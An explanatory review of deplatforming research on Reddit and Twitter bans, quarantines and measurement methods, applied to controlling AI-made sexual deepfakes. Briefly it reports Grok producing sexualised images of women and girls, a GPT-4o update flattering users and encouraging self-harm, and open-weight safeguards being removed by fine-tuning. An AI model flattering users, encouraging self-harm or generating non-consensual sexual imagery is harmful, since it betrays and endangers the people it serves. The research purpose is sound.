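# What deplatforming research shows about controlling AI-generated abuse where it is distributed

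## Bans, points of control, and how their effects are measured

Deplatforming means removing a person, community or service from the platform or supplier that carries it. Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums called subreddits, closed several of them in 2015 under a new rule against harassment. The term spread as YouTube, Facebook and Twitter (now X) banned provocateurs and conspiracy theorists, including the American broadcaster Alex Jones in 2018. The practice became politically contentious when the large platforms suspended Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Supporters say bans protect ordinary users from harmful material. Critics say private companies make these decisions without accountability and sometimes silence legitimate dissent.

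Researchers have measured the effects of bans for most of a decade, mainly on abuse that people wrote themselves. AI has since made other kinds easy to produce. In December 2017 Reddit users were putting celebrities' faces into nude pictures with a face-swap model. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recounts how, eight years later, users of X got its built-in chatbot Grok to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. Companies can try to stop a model from making such pictures, or they can act later, through hosting, posting, search, payment and app stores. How far the findings about bans apply to AI-made abuse depends on why the bans worked.

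### The forms a ban takes

A community ban closes a whole group, forum or subreddit, regardless of what individual members did. Members keep their accounts and can immediately continue elsewhere on the same site. An account ban removes one user's or organisation's account, temporarily or permanently, but its followers can stay on the site.

Reddit also uses a milder measure called quarantine, which keeps a community open but hides it from search and recommendations and makes visitors click through a warning screen to enter. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum with over 250,000 subscribers that Reddit quarantined on 28 September 2018. Reddit intended quarantine partly as a warning to the community, and it closed another quarantined forum, r/The_Donald,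 a year after quarantining it.

Platforms depend on other companies for servers, domain names and payment processing, and any of these companies can withdraw its services. Amazon's hosting business stopped serving Parler, a social network popular with the American far right. In May 2025 MrDeepFakes, the most notorious site for sexual deepfakes (sexual images or videos of real people, made or altered with AI without their consent), shut down and posted a notice that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service.

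Research covers these forms unevenly. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) gathers 25 moderation actions from 2015 to 2023, chosen largely because earlier researchers had studied them. Fifteen are community bans, two are community bans after which members moved to another site, six are quarantines, and two are post-removal campaigns. All 25 happened on Reddit, and much of what is treated as general knowledge about deplatforming is based on that one platform.

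### One image, from tool to payment

Ding and colleagues sort the technology behind sexual deepfakes into eleven categories, from training datasets to payment processors. Making a single nude deepfake of a coworker involves most of them.

The supply of tools is one point of control. A company trains an image model and publishes it. An enthusiast may then upload to a sharing site, such as Civitai or Hugging Face, a model adapter, which is a small add-on file that teaches the model one subject, such as one woman's face. More often, the abuser looks for a nudifier, an app, site or bot sold to make sexual deepfakes from ordinary photographs. The model's developer, the sharing site and the companies that host the nudifier can all intervene. The developer is the hardest to hold to account because nudifier operators do not disclose which model they use.

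A man can upload a photograph from a woman's social-media page and have a fake nude image within minutes. Only whoever runs the model can refuse the request. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block the request or close his account, but a nudifier's operator sells this service. If he runs the model on his own computer, nobody else can refuse.

Next he posts the picture on a forum or in a group chat. The platform can delete the picture, ban him or close the group. If the platform does nothing, its suppliers can cut it off.

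Search engines, advertising networks and app stores control much of how abusers find the tools and how strangers come across the pictures. The independent researcher Genevieve Oh, whose work Ding and colleagues cite, ran 6,000 Google searches that paired public figures' names with the word "deepfake", and 99.69 per cent returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page. Platforms have less control over the audience, because they can hide or label a picture but cannot retrieve the copies that viewers have saved and forwarded.

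Payment comes last in most accounts of the chain, though a nudifier may charge before it generates the image. Card networks, PayPal and app store billing can refuse to process the payment, but some sellers take cryptocurrency instead.

Controls on AI-generated abuse act at two layers, the model and distribution. Model-layer controls, such as training, refusals and output filters, limit what an AI system will generate. Distribution-layer controls affect how tools and their output reach people through hosting, posting, ranking, search, advertising, app stores and payment. A sharing site that deletes an adapter is acting on distribution, even though the adapter is part of a model. X is unusually close to both layers because Grok is built into it. American law has mostly targeted neither layer. Of the 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes that Ding and colleagues read, five explicitly target a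 technology company or product, and the great majority target the individuals who make, solicit or share the images.

### Why the model layer leaks

Controls on a model can stop abusive images from being made, which leaves nothing to remove, but they are weaker for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two releases by OpenAI. After outside evaluation found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model with over three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work.

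Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can switch off its filters and change the model itself by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), researchers have reversed protections in open-weight models with fewer than 100 such examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the developer cannot monitor use or trace an incident to its source, and that users can strip out watermarks. Modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making child abuse imagery.

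Model-layer controls still offer some protection because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards. Some protection may also remain after a model is downloaded. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered dangerous material out of a language model's training data so that the model never learned it. Casper and colleagues judge this approach promising for whole technical fields, such as dangerous biology, but weak for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language. Sexual imagery looks closer to toxic language in this respect, since Ding and colleagues cite work in which image models could still produce child abuse imagery after filtering.

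The argument from skill is also incomplete, because one competent operator can remove the safeguards and sell the result to thousands of people who couldn't do it themselves. But that operator needs hosting, customers and a way to take payment, so controls on distribution can have some effect.

### Which abuse, and which outcomes

AI-generated abuse includes sexual deepfakes, child abuse imagery, campaigns by fake accounts, scams and machine-written harassment. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes a January 2024 scam in which fraudsters filled a video conference with AI-made participants and got the engineering firm Arup to transfer 25 million dollars. On propaganda, it reports that people judged false text by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to be accurate more often than false text by human authors.

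Measured evidence on distribution controls exists mainly for sexual deepfakes, partly because their makers gather on open forums, advertise and accept card payments, so researchers can count what they do before and after a ban. The fraudsters who deceived Arup needed a video call and one employee with access to the accounts. They had no forum or search ranking to lose, so the kind of ban researchers have studied would have had little effect on them. Evidence is limited even for sexual deepfakes. Ding and colleagues list the knock-on effects of action against one part of the chain as a subject for future research. The most direct test so far, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025), found no overall decline on three other sites after MrDeepFakes closed.

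Studies define success differently. Activity is the number of posts, comments or active users. Toxicity is how abusive the text is, which researchers usually measure with a toxicity score estimated by a classifier. Migration is the movement of users to another site, often a fringe platform, which is a smaller site with looser rules that takes in banned users. Displacement is the broader term for activity that moves elsewhere after a control instead of stopping. Attention includes people who look without posting, and researchers can approximate it from searches and page views. Controls exist to reduce harm to victims, but studies of bans seldom measure that harm directly.

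The share of posts that are abusive and the total number of abusive posts can move in opposite directions, often because the overall number of posts changes. For example, a forum might have 10,000 posts a month, 10 per cent of them abusive. After a ban, the casual members leave and the committed ones rebuild elsewhere, with 2,000 posts a month, 25 per cent of them abusive. The new forum is two and a half times as toxic as the old one but produces half as many abusive posts, so a headline could accurately report either a rise in toxicity or a fall in abuse.

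Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that after Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill and r/The_Donald, the inflow of new users fell by 79.5 per cent and 58 per cent respectively, while misogynistic and racist language hardly changed. Posting by existing members fell by half at r/TheRedPill but barely changed at r/The_Donald. *Make Reddit Great Again* (2022), a study of the same r/The_Donald quarantine, argues for measuring other communities as well, because effects there can differ from those in the moderated forum.

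Counting posts about moving can mismeasure migration, because people who talk about moving may stay put. In *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, Ahmed (2026) examined Voat, a fringe platform modelled on Reddit, before and after Reddit closed r/FatPeopleHate in 2015. Activity in the matching Voat community rose from 180 interactions in 90 days to 46,750. The share that mentioned moving fell from 3.81 to 0.56 per cent, even though the number rose from about 7 to about 260, because other activity grew faster. These counts are also unreliable, since four in five of the posts that Ahmed's keyword detector flagged did not concern a move, and it missed 87 per cent of those that did.

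Harm to victims may not rise and fall with any of these curves. One picture that reaches a woman's colleagues can ruin her reputation or drive her offline, even though it counts as only one post.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

A forum's activity may already be declining before a ban, so a drop afterward does not by itself show that the ban caused it. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the ban (the counterfactual).

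Difference-in-differences takes the change in the banned group and subtracts the change in a comparable group that nobody banned:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $T$ is the treated (banned) group and $C$ is the comparison group. If the treated group goes from 100 posts a week to 60, and the comparison group goes from 100 to 90, the effect is (60 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −40 + 10 = −30 posts a week. The other ten of the forty lost posts would have been lost without the ban.

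The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the ban both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't check this after the ban, but they can check whether the groups moved together before it. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of comparison group. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, compared banned influencers with others who were banned only later, reasoning that people who are never banned are different. Trends ran parallel until the month before the ban, when attention jumped, presumably because of the scandal that provoked the ban. The study therefore measured change against the level three months earlier. Any effect of the scandal on later attention should be to raise it, so the researchers treat the decline they found as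 a lower bound on the ban's effect.

Displacement can badly distort the calculation. Suppose that ten posts a week move from the banned group to the comparison group, which then stands at 100 instead of 90. The formula now gives (60 − 100) − (100 − 100) = −40. But the total across both groups fell by only 20, from the 180 posts they would have produced without the ban to 160. The estimate is twice the real reduction because the users moved. Something like this could happen on Reddit, where many members of a banned racist forum went on to post in r/The_Donald.

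When there is only one treated group and no single good match for it, researchers turn to synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected groups built to imitate the affected one before the ban. With $J$ comparison groups, the synthetic version of the treated group at time $t$ is

$$\hat{Y}_{t} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j Y_{jt}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j = 1$$

where $Y_{jt}$ is the activity of comparison group $j$ and $w_j$ its weight. A computer picks the weights that best reproduce the treated group's history before the ban. The estimated effect at time $t$ is the observed value minus the synthetic one, $Y_t - \hat{Y}_t$. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and the two comparison forums stand at 180 and 120 posts after the ban, the synthetic forum has 126 + 36 = 162. A banned group observed at 130 is then 32 below its counterfactual.

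Researchers use a placebo test to judge whether such a gap could be due to chance. They treat each comparison group in turn as if it had received the ban, build a synthetic version of it, and measure how much worse the fit becomes after the ban date. The usual measure is the average squared gap after that date divided by the average squared gap before it. They then rank all the groups, including the one actually banned, from the largest ratio to the smallest. The p-value is the banned group's rank divided by the total number of groups, which is roughly the probability of a result this extreme if the ban had no effect. With $J$ comparison groups and one banned group, the p-value cannot be lower than $1/(J+1)$, however large the effect.

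Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reached this minimum on the message board 4chan. They ranked ten boards, including the one under study, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, twice the customary threshold of 0.05. They mark the result as significant because it reached the minimum, but it is weaker evidence than their result for the AI category of another site, where ranking first among 51 gave a p-value of 0.020. This kind of ranking needs at least 19 comparison groups to reach 0.05.

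Synthetic control also fails if the ban affects the comparison groups. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used other pornographic sections of the same sites for comparison. If former MrDeepFakes users posted there as well, the synthetic control would also rise, and the method would underestimate the increase.

### What scores and public posts miss

Most toxicity scores in this literature come from Perspective API, a free tool owned by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool and found it unfit for the role researchers had given it. It scores a short text in isolation, without information about who wrote it or to whom. It flags reclaimed slurs and African-American English too readily and misses hatred that relies on shared background knowledge. On its scale of 0 to 1, an abusive Hindi word scored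 0.10 and its English equivalent scored 0.97. The score doesn't correspond to any real quantity, such as severity or the share of readers who would object, and researchers choose their own cut-off for "toxic", often without reporting it.

The worst defect for studies of bans may be that Jigsaw retrained the model without notice. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by a net 49 per cent, though the prompts were the same. Anyone who scored posts as they came in, some before an update and some after, could have mistaken the effect of the update for the effect of a ban. Checking old results will soon be impossible, because the service will end on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Members of a forum facing a ban can also switch to coded language, which lowers their scores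 without making them less hostile.

The score is of little use for sexual deepfakes because the abuse is in the picture, and the text beside it may be a polite request or a thank-you. Researchers count posts and contributors instead.

Those counts cover only public activity. A banned forum has no new posts to count, so Cerulli and colleagues follow its members to other parts of Reddit or to Voat, and they include only users who had posted at least ten messages in the previous three months. This leaves out casual members, and people who only read never appear in the data. Banned users often move to less public services such as Telegram, and platforms have been cutting researchers' access to data for years. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could count people who posted deepfakes but not people who viewed them, and on 4chan, where everyone is anonymous, they could not count the people posting either.

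To account for silent audiences, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured interest in banned people through Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which can be tracked wherever those people go after a ban. The method works only for well-known people. The study dropped 35 people whose data were missing or too noisy, and a woman whose colleague has made a deepfake of her will rarely have a Wikipedia page.

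## Closing a community: what its members do next

Researchers cannot see a forum's silent readers, but they can follow the members who posted there and kept their accounts. When Reddit closes a subreddit, those members lose their meeting place and its approving audience, but the rest of the site stays open to them. Some leave Reddit altogether. The others move to communities with different rules and members, and whether the ban has reduced abuse on the site or only moved it depends on what they post there.

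### Reddit's 2015 bans

On 10 June 2015 Reddit closed r/FatPeopleHate, a forum with over 150,000 subscribers that ridiculed pictures of overweight people. In August it closed r/CoonTown, a forum with over 20,000 subscribers devoted to violent racism against Black Americans. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) examined what everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum wrote anywhere on Reddit during 2015. This group included 22,211 people from r/FatPeopleHate and 3,347 from r/CoonTown.

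Reddit did not choose which forums to ban at random, so the researchers compared the members with similar users who had not lost a forum. They took 200 other subreddits that members used heavily, collected the other people who posted there, and paired each member with the one whose account was most similar in age, number of posts and karma (the votes other users had given its comments). The pairing mattered because activity fell across Reddit that summer. In July the company dismissed an employee many volunteer moderators relied on, and 2,278 subreddits shut down in protest. Members who stayed on Reddit posted less after the bans, but so did their matches, and the researchers found no significant evidence that the bans had caused the decline.

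The bans led some members to abandon their accounts. Of the r/FatPeopleHate members, 21.2 per cent stopped posting, against 10.5 per cent of matched users. Of the r/CoonTown members, 21.3 per cent deleted their accounts, against 13.4 per cent of matched users. These figures do not prove that the people themselves left, since one person can have several accounts.

To measure hate speech, the researchers had a program pick out the 100 words that most distinguished each forum from Reddit as a whole. They then removed by hand the words that people mostly use in other ways, such as "IQ" and "cellulite", leaving 18 words for r/FatPeopleHate and 23 for r/CoonTown. After the bans, the gap between how often members and their matches used these words shrank by 90.6 per cent for r/FatPeopleHate and 81.1 per cent for r/CoonTown. With the unfiltered lists, it shrank by 82.0 and 59.1 per cent.

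Much of this fall may have happened because members could no longer post in the forum itself. The researchers counted words across a member's whole activity on Reddit, so the figures from before the ban include posts in the forum. Suppose a member writes 100 posts a month, 40 of them in the forum, where half are hateful, and 60 elsewhere, where one in twenty is. He writes 20 + 3 = 23 hateful posts a month. After the ban he writes all 100 elsewhere, still at one in twenty, so five are hateful. His hate speech has fallen by 78 per cent, although he treats people outside the forum exactly as he did before. The reduction is real for Reddit, because the 18 missing posts did not turn up anywhere else on the site, but it is no evidence that the ban changed his views or how he behaves.

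### The communities that took them in

Chandrasekharan and colleagues also checked whether members had taken their hate speech to other subreddits. They identified 1,201 subreddits where former r/FatPeopleHate members had posted before the ban and at least doubled their posting after it, and 275 such subreddits for r/CoonTown. Most r/FatPeopleHate members went to forums on unrelated topics, such as video games and television series, or to r/RoastMe, where people post photographs and invite insults. Most r/CoonTown members went to subreddits where racism was already present, such as r/The_Donald and r/BlackCrimeMatters.

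Neither the newcomers nor the existing users of these subreddits changed their use of hate words by a statistically significant amount. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and measures how far later values depart from it. Hate words did become more common in the subreddits that r/CoonTown members joined, but their use had also spiked before the ban, and the test could not attribute the rise to the ban. The researchers also pooled posts from hundreds of subreddits, so deterioration in a few of them could go undetected. r/The_Donald is an obvious candidate. Chandrasekharan and colleagues note in their later quarantine study that former r/CoonTown members more than doubled their posting there, and Reddit closed that forum too, five years after the r/CoonTown ban.

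It is less clear why the newcomers held back. The 2017 study proposes that the norms and moderators of established subreddits stopped them, and users told the researchers that some communities were policing themselves for fear of being banned next. Reddit also closed copycat forums such as r/fatpeoplehate2 before they could grow, and others died out within weeks. Some of the most committed members may have moved to Voat, where the abuse continued.

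*Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023) offers some independent support for the idea that people adapt. It tracks 16,686 people who commented in subreddits during the month before Reddit banned those subreddits. In the communities they joined afterwards, these people matched others' use of function words, such as pronouns and articles, more closely than before. Their matching of formality returned to roughly its earlier level. This suggests that migrants adjust to the people around them, though picking up a community's sentence habits doesn't mean they became polite.

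### The 2020 ban

On 29 June 2020 Reddit closed nearly 2,000 subreddits under a new policy against promoting hatred, including r/The_Donald and the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) studied 15 of the most popular. They began with 194,000 commenters and kept the 16,828 who had commented in at least one of the forums every month from December 2019 to March 2020, so their results describe only regular commenters. They analyzed 16 million comments from the seven months before the ban and the seven months after it, scoring them with Detoxify, an open-source classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1 and agrees closely with Perspective.

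Unlike the 2017 study, this one compared only what members wrote outside the banned forums, before and after the ban. Posts in the banned forums therefore cannot inflate the effect, and a fall means that members behaved differently in places that remained open.

Of the 16,540 regulars who had also commented elsewhere on Reddit, 15.6 per cent posted nothing in the seven months after the ban. In 14 of the 15 forums, the people who left had been more toxic than those who stayed. Among those who stayed, median toxicity fell 6.6 per cent, from 0.137 to 0.128. These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group.

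A year later, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025) added a comparison group in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*. They compared the same members with about 17,000 regulars of r/AskReddit, r/worldnews and r/politics, which brought the dataset to 53 million comments by nearly 34,000 users. Only 1.8 per cent of the comparison group left Reddit, against 15.6 per cent of the members, so the ban probably accounts for about 14 of those 15.6 percentage points. Among the members who stayed, the new estimate of the fall in toxicity was 4.1 per cent.

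The 2025 estimate is lower mainly because it uses means, while the 2024 analysis used medians. Unlike a median, a mean reflects how far extreme cases lie from the middle, so a few people who become much more toxic will hold the mean up while the median falls. Mean toxicity among former members fell from 0.147 to 0.141, or 4.1 per cent, before the comparison group's change is subtracted. Subtracting it made almost no difference, because the comparison group's toxicity barely moved, from 0.120 to 0.119.

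The comparison group makes more difference to the findings on activity. Former members wrote 32 per cent fewer comments elsewhere on Reddit after the ban, which the 2024 analysis counted as a marked reduction. But the comparison group, which had not lost a forum, wrote 28 per cent fewer. The ban therefore explains little of the decline, since people chosen for being active in one period tend to be less active in the next.

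Both analyses may understate the effect on r/The_Donald, whose members make up a quarter of the sample. Reddit had already restricted that forum in February 2020, when it removed several moderators and let only approved users start new threads. According to *Make Reddit Great Again*, participation stopped within weeks. Much of the "before" period for these members came after the forum had gone inactive, so any change in their behavior that began in March 2020 would shrink the measured difference.

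### The minority that became more hostile

In the 2024 analysis, about 5 per cent of those who stayed, or roughly 700 people, raised their average toxicity by more than 0.1. Cima and colleagues describe this as a rise of over 70 per cent from the pre-ban level, but they divided 0.1 by the median for the whole group, 0.137, rather than by each person's own starting score. The 5 per cent would include someone who went from 0.05 to 0.16, more than tripling their score, as well as someone who went from 0.40 to 0.51, a rise of about a quarter.

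An average offsets these people against others who improved. Among r/The_Donald members, the increases and decreases cancelled out exactly. But among people whose score moved by more than 0.25, the increases outweighed the decreases in 11 of the 15 forums. Shifts that large, in either direction, affected about 0.2 per cent of users in the comparison group, while the share in the banned forums reached almost 6 per cent.

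Some of this could be noise, because a person who comments only a few times after a ban can easily get an extreme average toxicity score by chance. Cima and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with people who had stayed active throughout, and also counted toxic comments instead of averaging scores. They still found the hostile minority.

Its members did not generally become more active. Of everyone who stayed, 16 per cent became both more toxic and more active, while 38 per cent became less toxic and less active. Other users did not give the newly hostile users more votes. The researchers infer that the minority had a limited effect on Reddit, which is reasonable for the site as a whole, but the improvement in everyone else does not help a person harassed by one of the 700.

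A platform that could predict these reactions might choose its measures differently. In *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025) described the same 16,828 regulars by 753 traits covering their behaviour, language, relationships and psychology. They sorted each person's change after the ban into five classes, from a large decrease to a large increase, and trained models to estimate what share of a group would fall into each. A small set of traits helped to predict changes in activity, toxicity and the range of communities people used. Most of the others helped with only one of these or hardly at all. Changes in the range of communities were the hardest to predict. A platform could use these models to estimate how many members a ban would antagonise, but not which ones.

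### Quarantine leaves the members together

Unlike closing a community, quarantine keeps newcomers away without dispersing existing members. As the previous section described, it sharply reduced the inflow of new users to r/TheRedPill and r/The_Donald but left the language of the two forums almost unchanged. Reddit had told the moderators of r/TheRedPill that the quarantine would end only after a sustained reduction in misogyny. Chandrasekharan and colleagues measured misogyny in r/TheRedPill with a list of 1,300 terms, and racism in r/The_Donald with a list of 100. One of the researchers read 100 flagged posts from each forum and judged 87 from r/TheRedPill to be misogynistic and 82 from r/The_Donald to be racist. Use of the misogynistic terms dipped briefly while members of r/TheRedPill discussed the quarantine, then returned to its old level.

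Members generally did not move their posts to related subreddits. Of 100 such subreddits that the researchers tracked for r/The_Donald, only nine gained a significant number of posts, and many lost some. The researchers could not determine whether newcomers stayed away because of the warning screen or because the forum had disappeared from search and recommendations.

The two studies of r/The_Donald's quarantine seem to disagree about its effect on activity. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found a small rise in posting that could have been due to chance. *Make Reddit Great Again* reports that comments fell 10.7 per cent below forecast, and those by the forum's core users 27 per cent below. The results probably differ because the first study estimated the immediate change at the time of the quarantine, when members had something new to talk about, while the second averaged over the following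 30 weeks, as activity declined.

The share of core users' comments that scored as severely toxic also changed over those 30 weeks. It dropped at once, then rose above its earlier level. Its average over the whole period was 6.4 per cent below forecast. The closure would have looked like a success or a failure depending on whether a study ended after a month or covered only the final weeks.

The restriction of February 2020, which in effect closed the forum, had stronger effects elsewhere on Reddit. Core users started a third fewer threads in other subreddits than forecast, partly because many had left for a site of their own. The share of their comments there rated severely toxic was 3.5 per cent higher than forecast, even when the researchers excluded the weeks of the George Floyd protests. Among the politically slanted news sites they linked to, the right-leaning share rose from 53 to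 63 per cent. Losing the forum did not moderate these members as the 2015 bans might have suggested.

### Comparing bans with one another

These studies used different time windows, measures of abuse and definitions of a member, so it is hard to know how much of the variation in their results comes from the bans themselves. Cerulli and colleagues built a dataset of 25 moderation actions so that researchers could compare them. It contains 38.7 million messages by 339,125 users, from three months before each action to three months after. Researchers can compare posts in a quarantined forum before and after the quarantine, and for two of the bans they can follow people who kept the same username on Voat.

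Researchers can now apply one measure to fifteen community bans, dating from August 2017 to March 2022, and see whether the effect changed over time. They can also test whether an earlier quarantine alters the response to a ban, because r/The_Donald and r/ChapoTrapHouse were both quarantined before they were banned. With more than the 2020 ban to study, they can train a model on one ban and test whether it predicts the response to another.

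The published counts differ widely between communities. The table shows how active former members were in other parts of Reddit in the three months before and after each ban.

| Closed community | Date of ban | Members active elsewhere, before and after | Their comments elsewhere, before and after | Change in comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChapoTrapHouse | June 2020 | 6,743 → 6,324 | 1,272,364 → 1,279,975 | +1% |
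| r/The_Donald | June 2020 | 2,364 → 1,948 | 680,784 → 488,109 | −28% |
| r/Incels | November 2017 | 2,551 → 2,008 | 841,379 → 563,354 | −33% |
| r/SanctionedSuicide | March 2018 | 450 → 311 | 142,493 → 52,442 | −63% |
| r/GunsForSale | March 2018 | 231 → 193 | 33,758 → 5,222 | −85% |
| r/DarkNetMarkets | March 2018 | 756 → 394 | 119,036 → 16,348 | −86% |

Members of r/ChapoTrapHouse, a political forum, kept commenting elsewhere on Reddit as much as before. Members of r/GunsForSale and r/DarkNetMarkets, which centred on buying and selling, almost stopped. Perhaps people who came to Reddit to trade had little other reason to stay. The counts cannot confirm this explanation, because the dataset has no comparison groups and some decline is normal among people selected for being active. Reddit also closed the two trading forums on the same day, so any other change on the site that month would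 have affected both. Three months is also a short window, given how long toxicity took to return after the quarantine of r/The_Donald.

### When closing a community works

The evidence fits the idea that banning a community works mainly by separating its members from one another. If so, a ban's success depends on members wanting a shared place, and on the remaining places having norms that restrain them.

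The comparison with quarantine suggests that members' abuse depended partly on the company they kept. Members of quarantined forums stayed together and went on talking as before, whereas members of banned forums lost that company and, on average, wrote a little less abusively elsewhere. Cima and colleagues also found that comments in the banned forums earned higher scores than comments by the same people elsewhere on Reddit. But a comment's toxicity had almost no link to its score in either setting, so the forums seem to have tolerated abuse more than they rewarded it.

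The evidence on norms is less direct, since nobody has randomly assigned banned members to strict and lax communities. After the 2015 bans, most r/FatPeopleHate members ended up either in forums about games or television, where moderators could remove ridicule of fat people as off-topic, or in r/RoastMe, which allowed insults. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) reports that on Voat, which had much looser rules, average toxicity in general-interest communities rose from 0.12 to 0.25 in the period up to September 2018, as banned Reddit users arrived.

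A ban is less likely to change the behavior of members who did not come for the community. If a man visits a deepfake forum only to get a picture of a particular woman, the ban removes his supplier, but he can find another without joining a community whose norms might restrain him.

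## Banning an account: cutting a speaker off from an audience

Banning an account separates a speaker from an audience that stays on the platform, whereas closing a forum separates its members from one another. Someone who has posted on one platform for years has followers who see each new post without looking for it. The platform's recommendation system also uses its record of who clicked on, shared and answered earlier posts to decide whom to show the next one. People know the account's name and can search for it or tag it. A banned speaker loses all of this at once and has to rebuild it under another name or on another site.

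Accounts gain followers slowly, and people rarely unfollow them. *Dominance or Fair Play in Social Networks* (2025), which draws on nearly two million posts by 111 Facebook influencers from 2014 to 2024, reports that follower counts typically only rise. Even influencers who posted nothing for more than six months kept most of their followers. After a ban, the count starts again from zero, and someone who gains 500 followers a week would need almost four years to get back to 100,000.

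Penalties milder than a ban leave an account's followers in place. X attaches corrections written by other users, called community notes, to misleading posts. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) reports that these notes had no consistent effect on the corrected accounts' follower counts. Large accounts that received a note on the same day as the post gained followers more slowly for a short time but did not lose followers in the longer term.

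### Three bans on Twitter

Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, studied three men whom Twitter had banned: Alex Jones, the British far-right commentator Milo Yiannopoulos, and Owen Benjamin, an American comedian who spread antisemitic conspiracy theories. Twitter deleted their tweets and quickly banned any new account they opened under their own names. The researchers collected more than 49 million tweets from the six months before and the six months after each ban.

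The researchers used an interrupted time series to estimate how far the number of tweets about each banned man fell below its earlier trend. They then repeated the analysis with a comparison account that Twitter had not banned, chosen for its similar rhetoric and roughly similar number of followers. For Jones, this was the account of the Drudge Report, a conservative news site.

| | Alex Jones | Milo Yiannopoulos | Owen Benjamin |
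|---|---|---|---|
| Date of ban | September 2018 | July 2016 | April 2018 |
| Followers at the time | 898,610 | 338,000 | 122,634 |
| Tweets about him, against the earlier trend | −87% | −90% | −98% |
| Tweets about him, against the comparison account | −64% | −81% | −79% |
| Supporters' tweets (median change) | −9.3% | −10.0% | −18.5% |
| Supporters' severe toxicity score (median change) | −1.2% | −12.5% | −3.8% |

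Critics often predict that banning someone will draw attention to him, but on Twitter, at least, any such effect did not last. The size of the fall in tweets about the three men is hard to interpret, though, because those tweets had jumped just before the bans. Each man had caused a scandal, and opponents were calling on Twitter to act until it did. Jones's case is especially hard to interpret, since Facebook, YouTube and Apple had removed him a month earlier and people were still arguing about it. The comparison accounts can correct for changes across Twitter as a whole, but not for the end of a scandal they were not part of. Some of the fall also happened because nobody can reply to a deleted account, and tweets mentioning Jones's handle went from 520 a day to three.

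It is less certain whether the men's ideas also faded. The researchers chose 20 words and hashtags associated with them, such as #pizzagate, the label for a conspiracy theory about child abuse by prominent Democrats. Thirteen were less common than expected from the earlier trend, and seven were more common. These results depend heavily on the trend. Tweets with the hashtag #qanon8chan fell from 159 a day before Jones's ban to 58 a day afterwards, but this counts as a 90 per cent rise in the analysis because the earlier trend pointed to an even steeper fall.

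Jhaver and colleagues identified 9,066 supporters, defined as people who had tweeted about one of the three banned men at least ten times before his ban. On average across the three groups, supporters posted 12.6 per cent fewer tweets after the bans, and the toxicity of their tweets fell by 5.8 per cent. Most of the drop in toxicity came from Yiannopoulos's supporters. Neither calculation has a comparison group, so much of the decline in tweets may be the drop that normally occurs among people selected for being active, as happened after Reddit's 2020 ban. The data also leave out any supporters whom Twitter had banned by the time the researchers collected the tweets.

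After the bans, about 3,900 supporters posted significantly less and about 2,800 posted significantly more. Measured as ratios, the decreases were larger than the increases among supporters of all three banned men. Jhaver and colleagues describe the increases as larger because they compare percentages. Among Jones's supporters, the median increase was 73 per cent and the median decrease was 51 per cent. But going from 100 tweets to 173 multiplies a person's output by 1.7, while going from 100 to 49 roughly halves it.

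### A hundred influencers

Three cases are too few to show which kinds of ban work better. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues assembled 165 bans of 101 people between January 2016 and September 2021. They found the bans by searching Reddit post titles for phrases such as "banned from" and confirmed each one in news reports or other reliable sources. YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter imposed the bans, 116 of them for hate, harassment or incitement and 23 for misinformation or manipulation.

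Compared with people banned later, the banned influencers drew more attention in the month of the ban and then steadily less. After twelve months, Google searches for them were 63 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been (95 per cent confidence interval 46 to 75 per cent), and Wikipedia views were 43 per cent lower (24 to 57 per cent). In the version published in 2025, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report the same estimates and add that bans from several platforms reduced attention further.

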